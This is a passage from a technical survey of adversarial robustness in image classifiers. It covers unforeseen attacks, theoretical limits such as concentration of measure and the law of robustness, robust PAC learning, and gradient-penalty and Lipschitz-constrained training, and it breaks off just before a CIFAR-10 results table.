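Training against perturbations in the norm ball could still be useful if robustness inside the ball brought some robustness outside it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker unforeseen when the attacker's perturbation set strictly contains the set used for training. Robust accuracy cannot rise when the set grows, so the important measure is how far it falls.

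In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that a network trained against one kind of change can be much less accurate when the attacker can also use another. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it was 71.0 per cent accurate under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose, for each image, between the L∞ attack and one with a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the choice was between the L∞ attack and rotating the image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels.

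Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised these figures to 61.1 and 65.7 per cent. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise lowered the second figure from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. On handwritten digits, training against three norms at once gave only about 50 per cent, partly because it made the network's gradients less useful to the attacks used in training.

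Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some data, no classifier can be robust to both of two small perturbation sets. In their example, each input has one strong value, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label y. It also has d weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. With d = 3,072 and η = 0.036, the sign of the sum of the weak values matches the label about 97.7 per cent of the time.

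- With an L∞ budget of 2η, an attacker can shift every weak value so that together they look like the other class.
- With an L1 budget of 2, an attacker can flip the strong value and leave the weak ones alone.

An input with label +1 after the L∞ attack has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the L1 attack. In both, the strong value is usually +1 and the weak values have mean −η. Any accuracy a classifier gains on one, it therefore loses on the other. The same is true with the labels swapped, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time when averaged over the two attacks.

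Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are more complicated. Combining the two sets in the example also creates a problem, because the same altered input can come from either class. If the input alone determines the correct label, the attacks must sometimes have changed that label.

### Attacks held back for the test

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test from six attacks that defenders agree not to train on. One limits the L1 norm, one warps the picture, one alters its JPEG compression, and three add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. For each attack, they add up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divide by the highest total achieved by adversarial training against that attack. They multiply the result by 100, so a network that scores 100 does as well as if its trainers had known about the attack.

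The table shows some of their results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The training budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

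Training on a small L∞ ball tripled the network's score against attacks not used in training. This is some of the best evidence for treating the ball as a toy problem whose solution also helps against other attacks. But raising the budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points while lowering the score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5. Choosing between these networks by L∞ score would therefore favor the one that does worse against unforeseen attacks. Even if robustness in a small ball is necessary for robustness in the wider sense, further gains in the ball need not bring a network closer to it.

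Later benchmarks show the same weakness. The revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* includes 19 gradient-based attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests 16 defended models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" that averages 23.5 percentage points across ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

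Combining many attacks widens the perturbation set, but can make it too wide. If one attack can change an image's correct label, the combined set includes the altered image, and a worst-case score will count the correct answer for it as a failure. Kang and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that an attack preserve the true label according to a human or some other authority, although the norm ball was meant to make that kind of human judgement unnecessary. They stop raising an attack's strength once the images confuse people, or once even networks trained against it fall below 25 per cent accuracy.

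## Can any classifier meet a well-defined attack model?

Even if everyone agrees on the perturbation set S(x) and a computer can decide exactly what belongs to it, a defender can still fail. There may be no robust classifier for the data, or finding one may take too many examples or an infeasible amount of computation.

In this section, d is the number of values in an input, n is the number of training examples, and v is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility introduced with Rejectron.

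### Concentration of measure

If you toss 3,072 fair coins, the number of heads almost always falls within about 80 of 1,536. This is a simple case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that contains a sizable fraction of the points is close to nearly all the others.

Suppose a classifier takes strings of 3,072 random bits and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. However the errors are arranged, an attacker can reach a misclassified string from about half of all strings by flipping at most 65 bits, or 2 per cent of the string. The best arrangement for the defender puts all the errors at one extreme, such as the strings with the most ones, but a string needs only about 65 more ones than average to be in that group.

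*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved results of this kind for a wide family of spaces. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that this line of work uses the error-region definition and assumes that the classifier makes some errors. The results therefore do not apply to a perfect classifier.

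Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which every input has a known correct label. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. A perfect classifier exists because the point's distance from the centre determines the answer.

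A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that had to stay on the sphere, so that the correct label could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains why such rare errors can be so close. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

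Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

This is the noise formula of Ford and colleagues with σ = 1/√d, the standard deviation of a single coordinate on the sphere. An error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier must reduce its errors to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and the measured distances were all close to this limit, so the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

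A robust classifier for the spheres can also be learned from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Inner points therefore form one tightly linked group, outer points have no links, and a small change to a new point does not affect whether it has links. Nearest-neighbour classification fails because an outer point is usually closer to inner points (about 1.64 away) than to other outer points.

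### A bound that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a harsher result that does not depend on the classifier making errors. They treat images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let U be the highest density that this class reaches, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. The share of the class that the classifier gets right, and that is safe from L2 changes of up to ε, is at most

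U · Φ(−√(2π) · ε)

If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, U is 2. Then at most 21 per cent of images are safe at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and at most 1.2 per cent at a budget of 1. Both budgets are tiny compared with the 3,072-dimensional cube's diagonal, which is about 55.

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so attacks succeed even against a perfect classifier near the border between the two halves of the cube. For these data, part of the impossibility result comes from the attack model.

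The guarantee is much weaker for the L∞ norm. With the same two classes and a budget of 8/255, the theorem shows only that at least 6.3 per cent of images are vulnerable. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the correct label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, the attacker can change the answer only for images whose first value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which make up 6.3 per cent of all images.

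Real images do not fill the cube evenly, so the theorem's guarantee depends on U. If a class used only half the range of each of its 3,072 values, its density could be 2^3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, some fifty times the usual ε. Photographs are far more concentrated than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". The bound also does not apply to a classifier that can abstain.

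They also show that high dimension alone does not make classifiers more vulnerable. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the image has b² times as many values, but the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The image's L2 norm grows by the same factor, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. When they compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that more varied images are harder to defend because their distribution is less concentrated.

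The tight limit on the spheres does not carry over to the dataset of real digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1 per cent of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network could therefore make about as many mistakes on digits and still be roughly five times as robust.

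### Classes that are far apart

A robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two natural images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and let a classifier give every input the label of the nearest natural image. If an attacker moves a natural image x by at most ε, the altered image is within ε of x and more than ε from every natural image with a different label. The nearest natural image therefore has the same label as x, so the classifier's output doesn't change. The argument works for any norm.

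Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in common image datasets and found them larger than the usual budgets require. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, connected whether a robust classifier exists to how concentrated the data are, the same property that weakens the bound of Shafahi and colleagues.

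This is good evidence, but not proof, that robustness is possible within the usual norm balls. A dataset is only a sample, and two unphotographed images with different labels might be closer together than any such pair in the dataset. The evidence also does not provide a usable classifier, since nobody has a list of all natural images.

Such a classifier would also keep the original label on the invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, so its labels would sometimes differ from people's.

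### More data for the same task

Even when a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning on the same data distribution.

As an example, suppose each input has 3,072 values, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.5.

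| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | about 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 93% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. On ordinary inputs, the noise largely cancels out, and 3,072 weakly informative values together give the right answer. An attacker can move every value in the direction of its faulty weight, so that the errors add up. With more examples, the weights get closer to the ideal, where they are all equal, and the classifier becomes robust.

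Image networks have a similar problem. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites Schmidt and colleagues for evidence that adversarial training overfits severely: the trained networks make few robust errors on the training images but many on new ones. This fits the large gains CIFAR-10 models have made from synthetic images.

### The law of robustness

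The size of the model may also matter. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L · r. Suppose a classifier's score has Lipschitz constant L and its answer flips when the score reaches 0. If an image's score is 1, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L to flip the answer.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits noisy training labels too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

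√(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. For a network with 10 million parameters, the formula gives about 3.9, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Lowering this to 1 would require about 154 million parameters, one for every value in the training set. Many networks have enough parameters to memorise their training labels but not enough, by this measure, to do it smoothly.

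The bound in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) requires data that obey a form of concentration of measure, parameters that are not too large, and a model that fits the labels more closely than a perfect predictor of their average could. The bound shrinks in proportion as the model's error rises towards that predictor's error, which is the noise level, so a network that does not memorise noise is exempt.

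The law does not explain why CIFAR-10 models fail at the usual budgets. It applies to inputs with a length of about 1, for which a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 would allow robustness to changes of about a quarter of an input's length. A plain mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7, so the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is about 2 per cent of its length. The law's hidden constants make this comparison rough, but the law seems to allow robustness to changes much larger than the usual budget.

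Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that the minimum Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network with m neurons is of the order of √(n/m), however large the weights. The general proof does not cover this case because it approximates all possible networks by a finite grid of parameter values, which is impossible if the weights are unbounded.

In July 2026, Shmalo proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear networks, including the common ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network bends the function along a flat surface. Near a typical point on that surface, the other neurons are linear, so they cannot cancel the bend. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at a bend, however large the original weights were. This bound let Shmalo build a finite grid of functions instead of parameters.

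The limit on weights is necessary for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. Shmalo gives a two-layer network with 2n neurons that fits any labels on n well-separated points with a Lipschitz constant below 5. A number of neurons proportional to n is therefore enough for a smooth fit and, up to a logarithmic factor, necessary.

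### Learning with any perturbation set

The results so far cover attack models defined by norm balls or similar distances. An attack model based on perception or on what malware authors can do lacks this simple geometry, and learning might seem impossible without it.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that, for any class of two-label classifiers with finite VC dimension and any perturbation set, a learner with enough examples can get as close as desired to the robust accuracy of the best classifier in the class. The perturbation set S(x) can be a norm ball, an LPIPS ball or all the apps that a fixed list of edits can produce. The learner has to know the set, but it need not be small, smooth or connected.

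The word "improperly" in the title means that the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class. The natural method, which adversarial training approximates, is to pick the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data. In ordinary learning, picking the member with the fewest ordinary errors works for every class with finite VC dimension. The robust version can fail even for a class with VC dimension 1, and for some such classes every method that picks a classifier from the class fails.

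A majority vote among several classifiers can be robust even if none of them is. Suppose 101 classifiers each misclassify one member of S(x), and no two misclassify the same one. An attacker can defeat any one of them, so each has zero robust accuracy on this input. But at least 100 of the 101 are right on every member of S(x), so their majority vote is correct on all of S(x).

The number of training examples the 2019 method needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. In August 2026, Montasser reduced this to a number proportional to the VC dimension, which also settled a conjecture from 2022. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to help develop several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently found the same result by a different method and extended it to problems where no classifier in the class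 is perfect. Their bounds match the best possible bounds for ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

Their proof for the case where some classifier in the class makes no robust errors is short:

1. Set aside one of the n examples, (xᵢ, yᵢ). Train a classifier on every possible subset of the others, requiring it to be right on the whole perturbation set of each example in the subset, and let these classifiers vote. Do this for each example in turn. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails, and for each of them pick one point zᵢ in S(xᵢ) where it fails.
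2. Now consider the classifiers trained on all subsets of the n examples. Those trained with example i are right at zᵢ. Of those trained without it, at least half are wrong there, because the vote failed.
3. A classifier's mistakes on the q points therefore reveal examples that its subset left out. Any particular pattern with at least q/5 mistakes can come from no more than one subset in 2^(q/5). Yet at least one subset in 16 produces that many mistakes, so there must be many different patterns.
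4. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns on q points when q is at least v, where e is about 2.718. This gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v, which is false once q exceeds 60v.

When each of the n examples is left out in turn, the vote therefore fails on at most 60v of them, and its expected robust error on new data is at most about 60v/n. The proof takes a single point from each perturbation set and never uses distance. The guarantee requires S(x) to be defined exactly, so that the learner can tell whether a classifier is right on all of it, but it holds whatever the set's shape.

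This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues because the two results concern different data distributions. The 2026 bounds cover the hardest distribution for each class, on which ordinary learning already needs many examples. In the Gaussian calculation above, ordinary learning needed only one example because the data were easy, and on easy data robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri draw the same distinction.

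The guarantee is also of little practical use for photographs. For linear classifiers on inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, v is 3,073, so the short proof guarantees a robust error of 10 per cent only with about 1.8 million examples. It also assumes that some linear classifier is perfectly robust. Without that assumption, the learner only approaches the best classifier in the class, which may be poor. For instance, if the perturbation sets of a cat image and a dog image overlap, no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

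The theorem also holds when S(x) contains images whose correct label has changed, and the learner then becomes good at mislabelling them.

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, point out that every class with infinite VC dimension is trivially learnable if S(x) contains all possible inputs. An attacker who can submit any input defeats every classifier that doesn't give all inputs the same label, which leaves almost nothing to learn.

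### Robust classifiers that nobody can compute

The learning theorems are about the number of examples needed and largely leave out computing time. The exact vote in the short proof involves 2^n classifiers, which is too many to compute even for a hundred examples. A random selection of subsets is enough, and the number required depends on the dual VC dimension, v*. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, so it is the largest number of classifiers that can be split in every possible way by choosing an input. For linear classifiers v* is about the same as v, but in the worst case it is 2^(v+1) − 1.

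Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that can only request the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a chosen set of examples will have substantial robust error if it makes fewer than v* requests, however much data it has. With v = 10, that can mean 2,047 rounds of robust training, whereas ordinary learning needs three rounds of ordinary training for any class. The newer method's requests can still run in parallel, and there are far fewer of them than the 2019 method could need, which is on the order of n^v, or about 10^47 for 50,000 examples and v = 10.

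Each request can be computationally infeasible. The learner has to find a classifier that is correct on every member of every perturbation set, and for neural networks even checking one norm ball exactly is NP-hard. Adversarial training replaces this search with PGD, so the theorems do not guarantee its results. But if robust training is efficient for some class and perturbation set, Montasser's method makes robust learning efficient too, at least when v* is moderate and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

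*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, 2019) studied problems where a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists this work among the main theoretical explanations of adversarial examples, alongside concentration of measure and the need for more data.

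For example, suppose each input contains 1,000 random bits and one extra value, and the attacker can change every entry by up to 0.1. The extra value is 0.05 if the label is 1 and −0.05 if it is 0, so a standard classifier can read the label from it without error, but the attacker can reverse its sign. The label also depends on the bits. It is 1 if a secret selection of them contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that one label in ten is flipped at random. Changes of 0.1 cannot turn a 0 into a 1, so a classifier that used the secret selection would be right 90 per cent of the time under any allowed attack.

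A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the secret selection. But finding it requires solving learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers have long considered hard enough to base encryption schemes on. On such data, a learner would end up with the fragile classifier even though the attack model is exact, a robust classifier exists and the examples are sufficient. Nobody has shown that robust features in photographs are hidden in this way.

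## Can standard training with regularisation meet one?

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step, which makes it slow. Standard training involves no attacks. It minimises the average loss on unmodified data, and regularisation adds a penalty that favours simpler or smoother functions:

average of L(f(x), y) + λ · R(f)

Here R is the penalty and λ sets its strength. R may depend on the network's weights or on its behaviour at the training images, but the trainer never searches the perturbation set S(x) for an input that fools the network. A fixed constraint on the weights also counts as regularisation. Can a network trained this way reach a low robust risk for some exactly defined S?

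*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* observed in 2014 that a network with one large enough hidden layer can represent almost any function, including one that resists attack. But the standard training objective does not favour that function over a fragile one that fits the data equally well, so the existence of a robust classifier does not mean that training will find it.

### A penalty in place of the attack

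In the linear model from the first section, an attacker can shift the score w·x much further than random changes of the same size do, so random noise in the training data almost never reveals the weakness. But the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. A trainer can therefore limit it by penalising ‖w‖₁, without building any attack images.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. Close to an image x,

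L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

and the attacker's best change is the step of the fast gradient sign method, which gives

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

where the maximum is over the L∞ ball. The left side is the inner part of the robust risk. Averaged over the data, the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient, so a trainer who minimises it is approximately doing adversarial training. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves straight along the gradient, and the penalty becomes ε‖∇L(x)‖₂.

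Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive a squared version of the penalty. In place of a hard limit, they charge the attacker ‖δ‖²/(2c) for a change δ. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, the attacker's gain after paying is at most

(λ/2) · ‖∇L(x)‖², with λ = c/(1 − cC)

where the gradient's norm is again L1 for L∞ attacks and L2 for L2 attacks. The bound holds only if c is less than 1/C, so the more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the attacks it covers.

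*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that, in practice, there is a one-to-one relationship between the average size of a network's gradients and its vulnerability. It also proves that, for many common designs, the L1 norm of the gradient before training grows with the square root of the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the L1 norm of an untrained network's gradient would be about seven times as large.

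### Where the approximation breaks

The penalty only measures the slope at x. Suppose the loss stays at zero until the image has moved by 0.01 in some direction, then rises with a slope of 100. The gradient at x is zero, so the penalty is zero, but at a distance of 8/255 in that direction the loss is about 2.1. Finlay and Oberman account for this with an error term ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its straight-line estimate within the budget. A guarantee then needs a wide gap between the current loss and the level at which the answer becomes wrong, a small ω(ε), and a small gradient, and the penalty directly controls only the gradient.

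A network can also shrink its gradient without becoming more robust. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is the slope of the margin between the two scores, multiplied by the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Multiplying every score by 5 changes none of the network's answers and makes the slope 5 times as steep. But a margin of 2 becomes 10, which cuts the probability of the wrong label from 0.12 to 0.00005, so the gradient of the loss shrinks more than 500-fold. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, researchers distrust defences based on small gradients until other kinds of attack have failed against them.

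### Weight decay, dropout and noise

Most networks already have generic regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training). According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, dropout, pretraining and averaging several models left networks about as vulnerable as before. A digit classifier of a type trained with dropout misread 89.4 per cent of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.25. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise.

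The same paper tried an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the attacker's budget, kept the network's training error above 5 per cent. Weaker penalties let it learn but brought no benefit. The penalty greatly overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network, because it assumes that one change to the image can push every unit in its worst direction at once.

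Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, thought weight decay deserved further testing. They returned to a linear model from the 2014 paper that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 had raised its error to 99 per cent. Strong weight decay and starting weights based on the average 3 and the average 7 lowered that error to 59 per cent, but raised the error on unmodified digits from 1.6 to about 4 per cent.

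Halving every weight of a linear classifier, along with its threshold, leaves the boundary where it was, so small weights alone do not make a classifier more robust. Galloway and colleagues explain the improvement by the effect of small weights on the loss. When the weights are small, digits that the model already classifies correctly still contribute to the loss, so the boundary depends on all the data instead of a few difficult digits near it. The weights come to look like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. This is a real improvement, but with two labels an error rate of 59 per cent is still worse than random guessing.

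Later work finds similar effects in small networks. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), stronger weight decay gave networks smaller Lipschitz constants and higher certified accuracy. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how densely the linear pieces of a network's function are packed around the data. Late in training this density drops and robustness improves, and the drop seems to come earlier with stronger weight decay.

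Generic regularisation provides little robustness on large photographs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used an ImageNet training recipe that already included weight decay, label smoothing and heavy data augmentation. Without a penalty on the input gradient, their network correctly classified 84.19 per cent of unmodified images but none under AutoAttack, even at an L∞ budget of 1/255.

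### Penalising the gradient directly

Early results with gradient penalties were mixed, partly because of what researchers penalised. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) penalised the gradient of the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, instead of the gradient of the loss. Multiplying all the scores by 5 makes this penalty larger, so the network cannot reduce it by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 3 on the 0–255 scale, their network was 48.2 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 2.1 per cent for a network trained with the older penalty. Their strongest attacks took only ten steps, so a better search might have lowered both figures.

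Finlay and Oberman went back to penalising the gradient of the loss, but estimated its size with less computation. They take a tiny step from the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and measure how much the loss changes. The resulting image is technically a one-step attack, but it is used only to measure the slope, and on CIFAR-10 the step changes each value by less than a twentieth of a brightness level. Because the step is not infinitely small, the estimate also picks up some of the curvature that an exact gradient would miss.

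They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and the training time.

| Training | Unmodified | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
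| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |

At 2/255 the penalty nearly matched adversarial training in half the time. At 8/255 it was almost 13 points behind the best network, as expected, because it relies on a straight-line estimate that gets worse with distance. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, the penalty raised accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8 to 47.2 per cent, but at 8/255 accuracy was only 4.1 per cent. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might have found more failures.

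Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a much stronger result on ImageNet. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on natural images only, with the loss

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ε is 4/255, after an adjustment for how the network scales its inputs. They tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Unmodified | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
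| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty achieved over 90 per cent of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 60 per cent of the computation. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48 per cent but reduced accuracy on unmodified images by about 1.5 points. With the penalty, each batch still took about two and a half times as long as in standard training.

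The missing four or five points seem to come from the error term. At unmodified images, the gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained networks are about equally small. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient and the curvature rise faster in the penalised network along the direction of an attack.

They also looked for signs of gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks to AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08. The network was 54 per cent accurate under a direct PGD attack and 63.59 per cent accurate on images made to fool the adversarially trained network. If the penalty had only hidden the gradient, those transferred images would probably have worked better than the direct attack. These results are encouraging, but all of the attacks were general-purpose, and it is not known whether an attack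 designed for this network would lower the 51.58 per cent figure. An attack designed for the MeanSparse model lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points.

Other researchers have since looked for penalties that take less compute and for better theory. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) argues that standard training with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, can serve as a surrogate for adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients by penalising the network's response along a few computed directions, seven in its tests on inputs of 784 values. Removing those directions from an attack reduced its effect by about two thirds. Training took less compute than adversarial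 training with three-step PGD, but at large perturbation budgets the resulting networks were substantially less robust than those from multi-step adversarial training.

### Why the activation function mattered

An activation function is the simple function that each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. GeLU and SiLU have almost the same shape, but with the corner rounded off.

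Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this corner had made earlier gradient penalties less effective. They took a trained ResNet-50, an older design, replaced the ReLUs in two copies, and trained every version with each method. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly. The second and fourth columns show accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, unmodified | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, unmodified | Adversarial, attacked |
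|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Smoothing the corner in ReLU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the input-gradient penalty, but by only one or two with adversarial training. To reduce the penalty, training has to account for how a change in the weights alters the input gradient. In a ReLU network, that gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edges, and ordinary differentiation ignores the jumps. Training may therefore flatten the piece that contains x while the next piece stays steep. In this experiment, the ReLU network trained with the penalty could no longer classify even unmodified images.

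Finlay and Oberman had some success with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their finite step may have helped, because it can cross from one linear piece of the network to another.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A trainer can also limit how fast the network's scores change everywhere, instead of only at the training images. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L, and let M be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · r. The answer therefore cannot change as long as r is less than

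M / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this certificate, unlike the one from randomised smoothing, needs only one pass through the network and no sampling.

The gap alone doesn't show how robust a network is. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

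The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a stack of layers with constant 1 also has a constant of at most 1. A linear layer stretches L2 distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, and an orthogonal W preserves them exactly. Early work added the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, which pushes W towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Newer methods either calculate W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always returns a suitable matrix, or adjust each training step so that W stays orthogonal.

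A Lipschitz constant of 1 is no use if the gaps between scores are tiny, so the training loss also rewards wide gaps. For example, it can add a penalty of max(0, √2 · ε − M) for each image, where M is now the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score. The trainer chooses the radius ε in advance but runs no attack.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following CIFAR-10 accuracies for its network and for BRONet, a competing network from 2025. The last three columns give the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly, with a proof that no perturbation up to the given L2 distance changes the classification.

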